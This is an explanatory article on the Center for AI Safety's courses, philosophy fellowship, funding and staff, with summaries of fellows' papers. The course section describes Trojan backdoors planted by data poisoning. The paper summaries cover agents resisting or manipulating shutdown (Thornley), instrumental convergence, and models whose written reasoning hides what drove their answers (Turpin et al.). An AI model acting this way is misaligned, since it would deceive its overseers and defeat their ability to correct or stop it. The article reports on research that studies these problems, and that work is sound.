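# The Center for AI Safety's courses, fellowships and compute cluster: who built them and what they produced

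## The Center for AI Safety, its founders and its funders

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS, pronounced "case"), founded in April 2022, is a San Francisco nonprofit that researches the dangers of artificial intelligence and tries to bring more people into the field. It became widely known in May 2023 for a public statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, which the center says more than 700 AI researchers and public figures have signed. Its lesser-known work includes courses for students, fellowships for scholars from other disciplines, and a compute cluster, a bank of powerful processors that outside researchers can use for free.

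CAIS calls this kind of work field-building. The term covers anything that increases the number, skill or resources of the people researching a subject, rather than doing the research oneself. CAIS's *Work overview* includes computing power, funding, teaching materials, workshops and competitions under field-building. The results of a field-building programme are harder to judge than a paper's because they come only through what other people go on to do, often years later, and some of them would have done it anyway.

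The field CAIS had in mind was ML safety, which is research, mostly experimental, on making machine-learning systems reliable and keeping them from causing harm. Machine-learning systems, the technology behind nearly all present AI, learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, had outlined the field in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a September 2021 paper with Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Safety Research* lists the paper's four problems. Robustness means withstanding hazards, such as inputs doctored to fool the system. Monitoring means spotting hazards, including functions hidden inside a model. Alignment means steering a system toward the goals its makers intend. Systemic safety means reducing hazards that surround a system in use, such as weak computer security. Graduate students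 could study most of these problems with ordinary experimental methods and without first accepting any argument about extinction, which made the field a practical basis for a course.

### What CAIS thought the field lacked

An early hiring notice from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) described the goal as a world where most machine-learning researchers know the arguments for risk from AI and a good share of them work on safety. The center's *CAIS Field Building* says the problem is too big for any one laboratory, so CAIS tries to lower the barriers for newcomers and equip people already working on it.

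In *About Us*, an early page on its fellowship site, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) called AI safety's concepts "nebulous, imprecise, and ill-defined" and argued that philosophers are well suited to clarifying them. It cited Nick Bostrom, Peter Railton and David Chalmers as philosophers who had already shaped the field. In *Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety*, Edson, Zhang and Hendrycks (2022) made a similar case to PhD students and postdoctoral researchers, arguing that conceptual research (work on definitions, arguments and frameworks rather than experiments on models) had influenced which directions the field took. The three examples are decent evidence that philosophers helped to start the field, but weaker evidence that a dozen more would change it.

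Cost was the main barrier to computing power. Safety experiments often need the latest models, and large models are expensive to run and awkward to set up. According to *Compute Cluster*, by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), this kept many researchers outside industry from doing advanced safety work. CAIS opened its free cluster in February 2023, according to *AISN #28*, its newsletter reviewing that year.

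### Hendrycks and Zhang

Sources disagree about who founded CAIS. The early page for philosophers names Hendrycks alone. Cause IQ's nonprofit database profile, *Center for AI Safety*, lists Oliver Zhang as co-founder, and some sources add Andy Zou, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University who has co-written several CAIS papers. CAIS's own material does not support the claim about Zou. *Andy Zou*, a profile in CAIS's magazine AI Frontiers, calls Zou a cofounder of the company Gray Swan AI but does not mention a role in founding CAIS.

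CAIS's tax return for 2022, which the data site Intellispect reproduces, provides firmer evidence about Zhang. It lists three board members: Hendrycks as president, Zhang as treasurer and Rune Kvist as a director. It reports that Hendrycks worked forty hours a week and was paid $119,465, while the other two worked five hours a week without pay. Hendrycks therefore led CAIS from the start, and Zhang was a co-founder who held office part-time in its first year. Zou seems to have been an early collaborator.

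Hendrycks was an established researcher before CAIS existed. He earned his PhD in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, under Steinhardt and Dawn Song. The World Economic Forum's *Dan Hendrycks* credits him with GELU, a small mathematical function used in many language models, and with MMLU and MATH, two tests that developers have used to compare models. The same profile mentions a fellowship from Open Philanthropy, which later became CAIS's largest known donor. Hendrycks wrote the Intro to ML Safety course. In 2023 he became safety adviser to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for a salary of one dollar and no equity, according to SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a contributor profile from a Singapore conference on AI.

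Zhang's documented work was mostly organising. Zhang co-wrote the announcement of the Philosophy Fellowship, answered questions from job applicants, and posted notices of the ML safety courses on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, under the name Oliver Z. Zhang later received the title of managing director. Zhang also helped start MATS, a training programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, although the co-founders listed on its website today are its chief executive, Ryan Kidd, and its chief operating officer.

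Zhang's current position is not publicly documented, and it is unclear whether Zhang still works at CAIS. A 2025 CAIS job advertisement, *Special Projects Manager*, describes a managing director who helps draw up project plans and deals with problems that staff escalate, but it doesn't name that person. CAIS announced two senior appointments in June 2026 without mentioning Zhang or a managing director, but this is only weak evidence that Zhang has left.

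### Who answered for the programmes

In 2022 and 2023, project managers ran the programmes from day to day. Thomas Woodside ran the 2022 summer course, for example, and the ERA Fellowship's *2024 Mentors* lists Josh Clymer as a former CAIS project manager. The organisation was small. Its tax return lists five employees at the end of 2022, while its early page, which also counts collaborators, lists fourteen people. In one notice, Zhang sought a project manager, an operations manager, a research engineer and a chief of staff, which suggests that the founders had been doing much of that work themselves.

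Cause IQ lists Bri Treece as the Center for AI Safety's chief operating officer in personnel data added in January 2024. By October 2025, Josué Estrada held the post. He had previously done the same job at the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a large philanthropic organisation. The center put him in charge of strategy and operations as it expanded its research, policy work and field-building, and also asked him to find long-term donors.

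On 2 June 2026 CAIS named Devin Kim president. Kim had led work at xAI on the tools and infrastructure for training its Grok models, and before that had worked on content and safety systems at Scale AI, a data company. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026) describes a role covering the research mission, the organisation's strategy, and its dealings with policymakers and the national security world. The role also explicitly includes strengthening field-building, with more infrastructure and technical resources for safety researchers and more openings for newcomers. CAIS described the presidency as new, although its 2022 tax return had already listed Hendrycks as president, probably as a legal formality.

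Four weeks later Phil Lau, a former head of operations at Google, became vice president of operations, and the Center for AI Safety (2026) placed its Program team under Lau. Lau thus oversees the programmes, which the president has a mandate to expand. CAIS did not name any individual programme's manager or mention Estrada in either announcement.

### General funding

CAIS's largest known donor is Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy recommends grants and a foundation called Good Ventures pays many of them, so the same money appears under both names. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety* records $5,160,000 in November 2022. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety* records another $4,025,729 in April 2023, and Good Ventures dates a last payment of $1,866,559 to October 2023. The three payments total $11,052,288 over eleven months, all of it general support,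 which CAIS could spend as it saw fit. A further $1,433,000 went to the Philosophy Fellowship and some smaller projects.

Open Philanthropy called the October payment an "exit grant" that would cover about a year of operations. Funders make such grants to give an organisation time to find other donors. The grant notice gives no reason for the exit. The exit may not have been final, because *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a profile by the data vendor Impala, lists Good Ventures among the donors for 2025, without an amount.

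The money from other donors is harder to trace. Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs give, contributed $909,000 according to Cause IQ, which gives no date. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a compilation from donors' tax filings, lists $1,455,200 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation in 2023 and $1,050,540 in 2024. That foundation manages accounts for individual donors, so the people behind the gifts are not identified. Grantable also lists $333,333 from the OpenAI Foundation in 2024 for safety research. Its 2024 entries total about $2.3 million, but Impala puts CAIS's revenue that year at $10.2 million, so more than three quarters of the income has no named source in Grantable's list. Some of it must have come from grants missing from the list, since Impala reports a single 2024 grant of over $1.9 million and Grantable's largest for that year is about $1.05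 million.

### The FTX money

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, gave heavily to causes that included AI safety. Crypto.news' *FTX probes $6.5m payments to Center for AI Safety* reported from a court filing that FTX sent CAIS $6.5 million between May and September 2022, starting a month after CAIS was established. FTX filed for bankruptcy that November. A competition immediately lost its funding because of the collapse, as Zhang confirmed on the Effective Altruism Forum.

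When a company goes bankrupt, its estate (the people who manage what is left of it) can sue to recover some of the payments the company made beforehand and share the money among its creditors. FTX's estate was reviewing such payments when it contacted CAIS. They spoke by telephone in August 2023 and exchanged emails in early October, but the estate said CAIS had not responded to its requests for a voluntary accounting. According to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023), the estate asked the US Bankruptcy Court in Delaware on 25 October for permission to subpoena CAIS. It wanted records of payments from FTX, its affiliates and its former executives, along with any contracts and correspondence, but was not suing for the money.

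Both reports date from the time of the filing, so it is unclear how the court ruled or whether CAIS repaid any money. CAIS filed its 2022 tax return on 15 November 2023, three weeks after the motion, and reported total liabilities of only $100,114. It had therefore not recorded a debt to the estate in its accounts for the end of 2022, though an organisation need not record a claim that it disputes or does not yet face.

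CAIS may have depended almost entirely on FTX at the start. The return shows contributions of $6,658,500 for 2022, too little to include both the FTX money and Open Philanthropy's first grant. Grantable dates the payment of that grant to 2023. If that is right, FTX supplied nearly 98 per cent of what CAIS received in its first year, and since CAIS spent only $816,760 that year, most of the money was still in the bank when FTX failed. Alternatively, the contributions could have come mostly from Open Philanthropy, whose first general grant and fellowship grant total $6,593,000, and the FTX money could have passed through another organisation. The balance sheet supports the first explanation. CAIS held $5.9 million in cash at the end of 2022 and listed no grants still owed to it, so money that Good Ventures paid in 2023 cannot have been part of the 2022 contributions. However, the return does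 not list donors, and Grantable's dates may not match the actual payment dates.

### The programmes in brief

Where the last column has "CAIS", CAIS paid the costs itself, and the money may have come from any of its donors.

| Programme | Years | Designer | Day-to-day manager | Funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML Safety Scholars | Summer 2022 | Dan Hendrycks (teaching material) | Thomas Woodside | CAIS |
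| Intro to ML Safety (online programme) | Rounds in 2023 | Dan Hendrycks | CAIS course staff | CAIS |
| Philosophy Fellowship | January to August 2023 | Anders Edson, Oliver Zhang and Dan Hendrycks (authors of the announcement) | Not publicly documented | Open Philanthropy |
| AI and Society Fellowship | 2026 | Not publicly documented | Not publicly documented | Not publicly documented |
| Compute cluster | Since February 2023 | Not publicly documented | Steven Basart | Schmidt Sciences |

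## The ML Safety courses

Dan Hendrycks spent eight months building Introduction to ML Safety, a course of recorded lectures, readings and assignments that CAIS made public online in August 2022. Newcomers to AI safety could already take AGI Safety Fundamentals, a curriculum by the AI researcher Richard Ngo that had reached hundreds of people. In *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety Course*, Thomas Woodside, Hendrycks and Zhang (posting as TW123, Dan H and Oliver Z, 2022) praised Ngo's curriculum as the best conceptual overview of the field. But they saw no equivalent for experimental research on machine-learning systems, and no safety course with the lectures and homework a university would need to adopt it. They also thought that most existing material assumed an unusual openness to the idea of existential risk from AI, meaning human extinction or permanent, drastic damage to humanity's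 prospects. A course for machine-learning researchers could not assume that openness.

### What the course covers

After a review of deep learning, the course covers hazard analysis, which borrows from industries with long experience of preventing accidents. One lecture divides risk into a hazard, people's exposure to it and their vulnerability. On a wet floor, the hazard is the slippery surface, the exposure is how many people cross it, and the vulnerability is how easily a fall would injure them. Three later sections each address one of these components. Robustness research lowers vulnerability, monitoring lowers exposure, and alignment lowers the hazard itself.

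The robustness section has a lecture on inputs that an adversary has altered to make a model fail. It includes methods that give a mathematical guarantee of how a network will behave in new situations. A monitoring lecture covers Trojans, which are models that behave normally until a particular input triggers behaviour an attacker has planted, for instance by poisoning the training data. Hendrycks included Trojans mainly because methods for finding them might also expose an AI that behaves well only until it has a chance to do harm.

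One lecture in the alignment section distinguishes honesty from truthfulness. A model is honest if its statements match what it internally represents as true and truthful if they are correct, so it can be honest and mistaken. The systemic safety section includes a lecture on using machine learning to defend computer systems, partly to keep AI technology away from reckless or malicious groups.

The course covered existential risk in full only at the end, where one lecture explained how to research safety without also making AI more capable. The final assignment encouraged students to judge arguments about AI safety for themselves. When the course was released, Hendrycks had not yet finished the lectures on AI systems that seek power and on how humans and AI might evolve together. Zhang, Rui Wang, Jason Ding, Steven Basart, Woodside, Nathaniel Li and Joshua Clymer helped design the course.

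A month later, an oil and gas engineer with industrial safety experience reviewed the course. *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course* praises the inclusion of accident models, which engineers commonly use, but criticizes the course for doing little with one of the main ones after introducing it. The reviewer also found the research categories hard to tell apart, because it was unclear what remained for alignment to fix if a robust model carries its goals over correctly to new situations. One answer is that a model can pursue the wrong goal very reliably, but the reviewer wanted the course to explain the distinction more clearly.

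More importantly, the reviewer doubted that the many techniques drawn from work on image classifiers would carry over to much more powerful systems. The reviewer also objected that the existential-risk section offered broad arguments and the opinions of famous people, but little on how today's systems might lead to a catastrophe step by step. Woodside, whose replies appear in the review, largely accepted the first point, though he thought the image work could still offer insight. On the second, he said that the section was incomplete. He rejected the reviewer's claim that protecting models against adversaries simply makes them more capable, saying that robust models tend to be less accurate. The reviewer had never worked in machine learning, so the review is a better guide to the safety engineering, and to how the material strikes an outsider, than to the technical content.

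### ML Safety Scholars

Students were already testing the course when CAIS released it. In May 2022, *Introducing the ML Safety Scholars Program* (TW123, Dan H and colleagues, 2022) had invited undergraduates to apply for a paid, fully remote summer programme, ML Safety Scholars (MLSS). Applicants needed calculus and some programming but no machine learning. The programme would spend two weeks on machine learning with material from MIT, three weeks on deep learning with lectures from the University of Michigan and New York University, three weeks on Hendrycks's course and one week on a final project. Each week would cover about three weeks' worth of university lectures and take 30 to 40 hours.

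Anyone could study the same material alone for free. MLSS added teaching assistants, deadlines, other students and a stipend, which was $4,500 for graduates, or $4,000 if they skipped the project. The money came from a regranting programme of the FTX Future Fund, FTX's philanthropic arm.

The fullest account of the summer is a retrospective by Woodside, the project manager, who spent at least 30 hours a week on MLSS while it ran. Woodside hired the teaching assistants, set the deadlines and worked closely with Hendrycks on the materials and policies. Zhang occasionally helped with operations. The nine teaching assistants were JJ Balisanyuka-Smith, Daniel Braun, Abra Ganz, Kaivu Hariharan, Joe Kwon, Nikiforos Pittaras, Ansh Radhakrishnan, Arush Tagade and Mohammad Taufeeque. They graded assignments and held a combined 16 office hours a week, spread across time zones.

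More than 450 people applied and CAIS admitted just over 100, of whom 63 graduated and 41 dropped out. Applicants had ticked a box confirming they had 30 to 40 hours a week free, but many later told Woodside they had thought the figure was exaggerated. Women's odds of dropping out were 5.5 times men's, for which Woodside gave an 80 per cent confidence interval of 2.6 to 12. The usual 95 per cent interval would be roughly 1.7 to 18, so the size of the gap is very uncertain, but chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Women more often cited other commitments or personal, family and health reasons for leaving. Woodside regretted being slow to offer extensions and to follow up with students who were falling behind.

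Woodside was also surprised to find 19 suspected plagiarists. Students who struggled with the assignments were more likely to copy, and he thought the stipend had probably made the problem worse. At least two students seemed to have enrolled for the money alone, planning to plagiarise everything, and CAIS expelled them without paying them. Woodside still defended the stipend because most graduates said they would not have taken part without it and only five called it their main motive.

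The deep learning assignments were so hard that students spent about two weeks on ML safety instead of the planned three. Woodside recommended dropping the introductory machine learning and giving more time to the other two subjects. Online discussion groups often failed because students kept their cameras off and there were too few assistants to lead the groups. Students particularly liked reading research papers, which Hendrycks had suggested partway through, and many said it had made papers less intimidating.

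In a survey at the end of MLSS, 44 of the 63 graduates said that it had made them think AI safety a more important problem, and one said less important. Every graduate answered, including any who were unenthusiastic, because CAIS withheld the final stipend until they did. The 41 dropouts had no final stipend to collect and did not answer. If none of them had become more concerned about AI safety, the share would fall from 70 per cent of graduates to 42 per cent of everyone who finished or dropped out. The survey was anonymous, which should have encouraged candour, but students waiting for their stipend may still have been generous in their answers.

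A change of opinion also doesn't necessarily lead to a change of career. Woodside called a later survey the real test of the programme and planned one for spring 2023, to learn what the graduates were doing and whether the course had helped. His retrospective goes no further than their intentions, such as one graduate's plan for an ML safety reading group at their university.

### The eight-week online programme

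CAIS did not repeat MLSS. In autumn 2022 it began running Hendrycks's course as an eight-week online programme for people who already knew deep learning, so it could leave out the deep learning instruction that had taken up most of the summer. Each week, participants watched about an hour of lectures, did readings and homework, and met for an hour's discussion with a facilitator. CAIS paid facilitators about $30 an hour.

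| Round | Dates | Hours a week | Stipend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2022 | 26 September to 18 November | At least 5 | $1,000 |
| Spring 2023 | 20 February to 21 April | At least 5 | $500 |
| Summer 2023 | 12 June to 14 August | 5 to 10 | $500 |

The autumn stipend came to $25 an hour for the minimum of 40 hours, and the spring stipend to $12.50. MLSS had paid roughly $12.50 to $17 an hour over its planned nine weeks. In autumn, only participants with the right to work in the United States could receive the stipend, though others could still take the course.

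The Center for AI Safety gave facilitators five days to apply for the first round and participants eight. One reader called the launch rushed. The organisers replied that unforeseen events had made them responsible for the round only a couple of weeks earlier, and that the lectures and homework were ready because they had already been used in MLSS. They gave much more notice for the spring round. The Center at first offered $1,000 for that round too, then cut the amount to $500.

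CAIS never publicly named a manager for each round. On the forum, Joshc, evidently Joshua Clymer, posted the autumn call, and an account named james posted one of the spring calls. That was probably James Aung, who answered participants' questions during a 2023 round. The post history of Oliver Z includes calls for all three rounds, so Zhang was at least a co-author each time. Posting a call doesn't prove that someone ran the course, but Clymer is the most likely organiser of the autumn round because he was also a CAIS project manager and had helped design the course.

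Commenting on the Center for AI Safety's spring announcement, someone who had helped design the course said that AGI Safety Fundamentals was better for surveying conceptual research and that MLAB, a programming bootcamp, was better for engineering skills. They said Intro to ML Safety was for people who wanted to know the latest experimental research and learn to read papers. By the Center's count, the two 2023 rounds introduced about 100 students, researchers and engineers to AI safety. This figure covers everyone the course reached and doesn't show how many finished, so it isn't comparable with the 63 MLSS graduates.

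### What CAIS thought MLSS was worth

In July 2023 CAIS published a mathematical model of what student programmes achieve for their cost. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* measures the benefit in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is 2,000 hours of work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to AI safety as adversarial robustness. For each participant, the model calculates:

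QARYs = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (research labour × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt

Scientist-equivalence is the value of an hour of someone's research relative to an hour of a scientist's, adjusted for the chance that a student never becomes a researcher. The integral adds up the other factors over 60 years. The programme's benefit is the total with the programme minus the total without it.

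The simplest example is a programme that spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2 per cent chance of becoming a research scientist, who would start research in two years and continue until year 60, with every other factor set to 1. That gives 0.02 × 58 years, or 1.16 QARYs per student. Without the programme, the students would have worked on topics irrelevant to safety, so all of this counts as benefit. Ten students produce 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per $1 million.

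The model uses a budget of $330,000 for MLSS, which is plausible because full stipends for 63 graduates would cost $283,500. The model then replaces the simple assumptions one group at a time.

| Assumptions added | Benefit in QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Actual budget and number of students | 64 | 190 |
| Career prospects | 90 | 270 |
| Ability and relevance of research | 340 | 1,000 |
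| Productivity, leaving AI and time discount | 6.4 | 19 |

The career step estimates each student's chances of reaching various jobs, and counts a professor as ten scientists and an engineer or PhD student as a tenth of a scientist. The next step raises the total because CAIS considered some research topics much more valuable than adversarial robustness. The last step divides the result by about fifty.

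Much of that cut comes from the time discount, which makes research 20 per cent less valuable for each year of delay. In the ten-student example, this discount alone would reduce 58 years of work to the equivalent of 2.9. CAIS reasoned that new research areas often grow exponentially, so an early researcher has far more influence than someone who joins a crowded field. The opposing view is that the most useful safety research needs more advanced models, in which case later work could be worth more.

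MLSS scored poorly against other student programmes mainly because of the model's assumption that it would make relatively little difference to which topics its students later researched. Discounting doesn't explain the gap, because it reduced most of the programmes' scores by a similar factor. The score for stipends for undergraduates with research openings also fell by a factor of about fifty, but was still 340 QARYs per $1 million.

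CAIS also compared MLSS with paying someone to study Trojans. It estimated that spending $250,000 on five years of a PhD student's work would produce 35 QARYs per $1 million, and that spending $500,000 on one year of a scientist's work would produce 170. Readers wondered how one year of work could be worth 84 quality-adjusted years. CAIS had rated Trojan research ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness and had assumed researchers with ten times the average ability, as Zhang confirmed in the comments. Another reader looked for the tenfold ability multiplier in the published code and found only values of one.

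The comparison depends on this assumption. With researchers of average ability, the two figures would drop to 3.5 and 17, and MLSS at 19 would exceed both. A funder can choose good people, so some allowance for ability is reasonable, but a factor of ten is reasonable only if the funder can reliably spot exceptional ones. CAIS described most of the model's inputs as first guesses and acknowledged that reasonable disagreement about which topics matter could change a result a thousandfold. The 19 is therefore useful mainly for seeing which assumptions matter. By May 2023, CAIS had decided not to run MLSS that year. It expected the online programme to be more cost-effective, but did not include that programme in this comparison.

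### A textbook for a wider audience

Hendrycks then wrote a textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, for readers with no background in machine learning research. It draws on safety engineering, economics and philosophy, and treats AI safety as a problem for society as well as for engineers. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* announced the free online text and a virtual course running from July to October 2024, and said Taylor & Francis would later publish a print edition. The course explains how current AI works, why many experts fear society-wide harm, and what governments and others could do about it.

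CAIS was still running the course more than a year later, and recruiting well outside computer science. Anders Edson of CAIS, a co-author of the Philosophy Fellowship announcement, wrote to a mailing list of political scientists to recruit academics and professionals for a round from 3 November 2025 to 1 February 2026. Edson wrote in *AI Safety Opportunity for Politics and IR Researchers and Professionals* that participants would spend about five hours a week online and receive a certificate at the end. Edson is the only person named in connection with that round, but may have recruited for it without running it.

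Coursera, a commercial platform for online classes, also hosts a shorter version called *Introduction to AI Safety*. The Center for AI Safety's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* credits Hendrycks with developing the original course and describes the Coursera version as an abridged and updated version of the book. The Coursera course is free, and its three modules cover what AI can do and what drives its progress, the main risks, and governance.

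## The Philosophy Fellowship and its 2026 successor

Through the Philosophy Fellowship, which ran from January to August 2023, CAIS paid trained philosophers to work full-time on questions that experiments could not yet settle, whereas Hendrycks's courses taught beginners to follow experimental research. According to the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023*, fellows would find a concept that AI safety researchers used loosely, analyse it using existing philosophy, and publish the result to guide technical work and strategy. One sample question was whether advanced AI could pose an existential risk, and if so how.

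### How the fellowship worked

Edson and colleagues offered each fellow $60,000, plus a housing stipend and student fees. Zhang answered questions under their announcement and told one doctoral student that fellows would have to pursue unrelated research in their free time. Zhang hoped to run the fellowship again the next year if it went well, but CAIS doesn't appear to have repeated it for philosophers.

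The fellows worked in San Francisco and heard from thirteen guest speakers. Nine came from philosophy and ethics, including Peter Railton of the University of Michigan, Hilary Greaves of Oxford and Shelly Kagan of Yale. The other four were machine-learning researchers: Rohin Shah and Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind, Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley and David Krueger of Cambridge. Halfway through, the fellows posted drafts for comment on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, in a series called *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables*.

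It is unclear who managed the fellowship from day to day. Edson is a plausible candidate, having been named first on the announcement and still recruiting for CAIS programmes in 2025, but neither fact is proof.

### The fellows

CAIS published a profile of each fellow. There are twelve, which matches its count of "a dozen".

| Fellow | Position at the time | Subject at CAIS |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell Barrington | PhD student, University of Michigan | Absolute constraints on AI agents |
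| Bill D'Alessandro | Postdoc, Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy | Risks from AI that follows duty-based ethics |
| Dmitri Gallow | Senior research fellow, Australian Catholic University | Instrumental convergence |
| Simon Goldstein | Associate professor, Australian Catholic University | Language agents |
| Jacqueline Harding | PhD student, Stanford University | Interpretability |
| Frank Hong | Recent PhD, University of Southern California | Human survival if AIs had stronger moral claims |
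| Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini | Assistant professor, Rutgers University–Newark | AI wellbeing; conflict between AI systems |
| Nicholas Laskowski | Assistant professor, University of Maryland | Honest AI |
| Harry Lloyd | PhD student, Yale University | Moral uncertainty |
| Robert Long | Recent PhD, New York University | Possible AI sentience |
| Nathaniel Sharadin | Assistant professor, University of Hong Kong | Regulation, research ethics and alignment |
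| Elliott Thornley | Postdoc, University of Oxford | Coherence and corrigibility |

Thornley studied corrigibility, an AI's tendency to let people correct it or switch it off. CAIS had advertised for PhD students and postdocs, but a third of the fellows were already professors. Some of their co-authors were not fellows. Goldstein, for example, wrote a midpoint draft with Pamela Robinson of the Australian National University and a survey of AI deception with Peter Park and several CAIS staff and affiliates.

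The fellows had different views on how to make AI safe. In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) argued for training AI systems never to commit certain acts, however much good those acts might do. D'Alessandro explored how an AI that followed standard duty-based ethics could still be dangerous. The two positions are compatible, since a designer can choose a few prohibitions without giving the AI a whole moral theory, but D'Alessandro's work suggests that the designer should choose them carefully.

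### What the money paid for

Open Philanthropy recommended a $1,433,000 grant for the fellowship, as well as a workshop on adversarial robustness and prizes for safety competitions at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* dates the award to February 2023, after the fellowship had begun and the conference had ended, so some of the money probably covered costs CAIS had already taken on.

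The whole grant comes to about $119,000 for each of the twelve fellows. CAIS has said at different times that the fellows produced 18, 21 or 25 papers, which puts the cost per paper at about $80,000, $68,000 or $57,000.

These figures probably overstate how much of the grant went to the fellowship, because they include the workshop and prizes, and neither funder said how much went to those. Twelve payments of $60,000 come to $720,000, about half the grant. The rest had to cover the workshop and prizes, plus any housing, fees, speakers and administration the grant paid for. If every fellow received the advertised amount, between $60,000 and $119,000 of the grant went to the fellowship per fellow. CAIS may also have paid for staff time or office space from its general funds, which would raise the true cost.

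The cost per paper is even less certain, because calculating it means counting an unpublished draft the same as a journal article and assuming that the fellows would have written nothing useful about AI at their own universities.

### Four of the papers

*Instrumental Convergence?* (Gallow, 2023) examines one of the main arguments for expecting advanced AI to be dangerous. The thesis of instrumental convergence holds that agents with very different goals will want many of the same means, such as resources and their own survival. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used it to argue that a superintelligent machine would probably cause a catastrophe by default. Gallow tested the thesis with decision theory, the mathematics of rational choice, by asking whether rationality alone would push an agent with random desires toward particular choices.

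He found three such biases. The agent tends to keep its desires from changing, to leave less to chance, and to keep more choices open for later. To illustrate the last, suppose one door leads to a single outcome and another lets the agent choose among three. If the agent's desires are random, each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, so it takes the second door three times in four.

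The bias against chance is subtler. Suppose the agent has three options, of which two are certain outcomes and one is an even gamble between two other outcomes. The gamble's value is the average of its two outcomes' values, and averages are less often extreme, so the gamble is less likely than either certain outcome to be the best option. If the values of the outcomes follow a bell curve, the agent picks the gamble about 30 per cent of the time rather than a third of the time.

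*Philosophical Studies* published Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* online in 2024. Gallow found no general bias toward self-preservation, self-improvement or acquiring resources, and concluded that the results supported Bostrom's prediction weakly at best. The main objection is that the bias toward future choices may lead to these other biases, since an agent usually has more choices if it survives and has plenty of resources. Christian Tarsney's *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025) partly supports this objection. Tarsney found some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but doubted that it predicts much, because people often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. The claim predicts more about an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which is the case that worried Bostrom.

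Developers try to choose what an AI wants, so assuming random desires is only a starting point. Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem: Three Theorems* (2023) examines whether they could design a useful agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proved that agents satisfying some innocent-looking conditions will often try to influence whether the button is pressed, even to their own detriment.

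A simplified case shows the difficulty. Suppose an agent values carrying on at *u* and shutting down at *s*, and there is a probability *p* that someone presses the button. The agent's expected value is:

ps + (1 − p)u

Lowering *p* by a small amount *d* changes this by *d*(*u* − *s*). If *u* is greater than *s*, the agent will accept any loss smaller than that amount to reduce the chance of a press. If *s* is greater, it will accept a loss to increase the chance. It leaves the button alone only if the two values are equal.

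But a useful agent can't always value shutting down and staying on equally. If an agent that makes paperclips values shutting down exactly as much as making nine paperclips, and exactly as much as making ten, then it values nine and ten equally and has no reason to make the tenth. Patience makes the problem worse, because an agent that cares about the distant future has more to lose from shutting down now and will sacrifice more to prevent it.

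The reasoning assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two outcomes it either prefers one or values them exactly equally. Thornley's proposed solution drops this assumption. The Future of Life Institute's *Elliott Thornley* uses the name Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST, for the condition. The agent prefers ten paperclips to nine if it runs for the same length of time in both cases, but has no preference between a longer run and a shorter one. It therefore has a reason to work well but no reason to give anything up for a longer run.

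The main dispute is whether such gaps in an agent's preferences would last. John Wentworth and David Lorell had already argued in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that an agent with incomplete preferences can often do better by its own standards if it commits in advance to choices that fill the gaps. Sami Petersen replied in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) with a decision rule meant to protect such an agent from exploitation without filling the gaps. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2024), Thornley and several colleagues trained simple agents in small grid worlds to behave roughly as POST requires. This shows that developers can train for the condition, but these agents were far less capable than one that might find reasons to abandon it. *Philosophical Studies* published the theorems online in 2024 under the subtitle *An AI Engineering Puzzle for Decision Theorists*.

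Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini were more hopeful because of a change in how people build AI agents. A language agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model to plan, remember and act, and stores its goals and plans as ordinary text. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, they argued that this design eases three problems. Developers can state a goal in words instead of relying on a numerical reward that may not capture what they want. Training is also less likely to instil a goal that only resembles the intended one. And developers can read the agent's plans, which is much harder with an ordinary neural network. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini wrote the paper for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, and *AI & Society* published it in August 2023.

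The obvious objection is that a neural network still does the reasoning, and the text it writes may not reflect how it reached its answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) by showing models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions, but their written explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

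Developers now also train language models heavily with numerical rewards, which brings back part of the problem Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini hoped to avoid. Still, they compared language agents with agents that have no readable plans. Text that is sometimes misleading gives an overseer more to check than no text, so their comparison holds up better than any suggestion that language agents are safe.

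Harding dealt with a question that this objection raises, which is how anyone can tell what a network represents internally. Researchers often use a probe, a small classifier that they train to read a property from a network's internal activity. A probe might predict whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. But a probe can find information that the network never uses. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), Harding therefore proposed three requirements for saying that part of a network represents a property:

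- The part carries information about the property.
- The network uses that information in its task, so removing it makes performance worse.
- The part can misrepresent the property. If a researcher changes its activity from singular to plural, the network should produce a plural verb.

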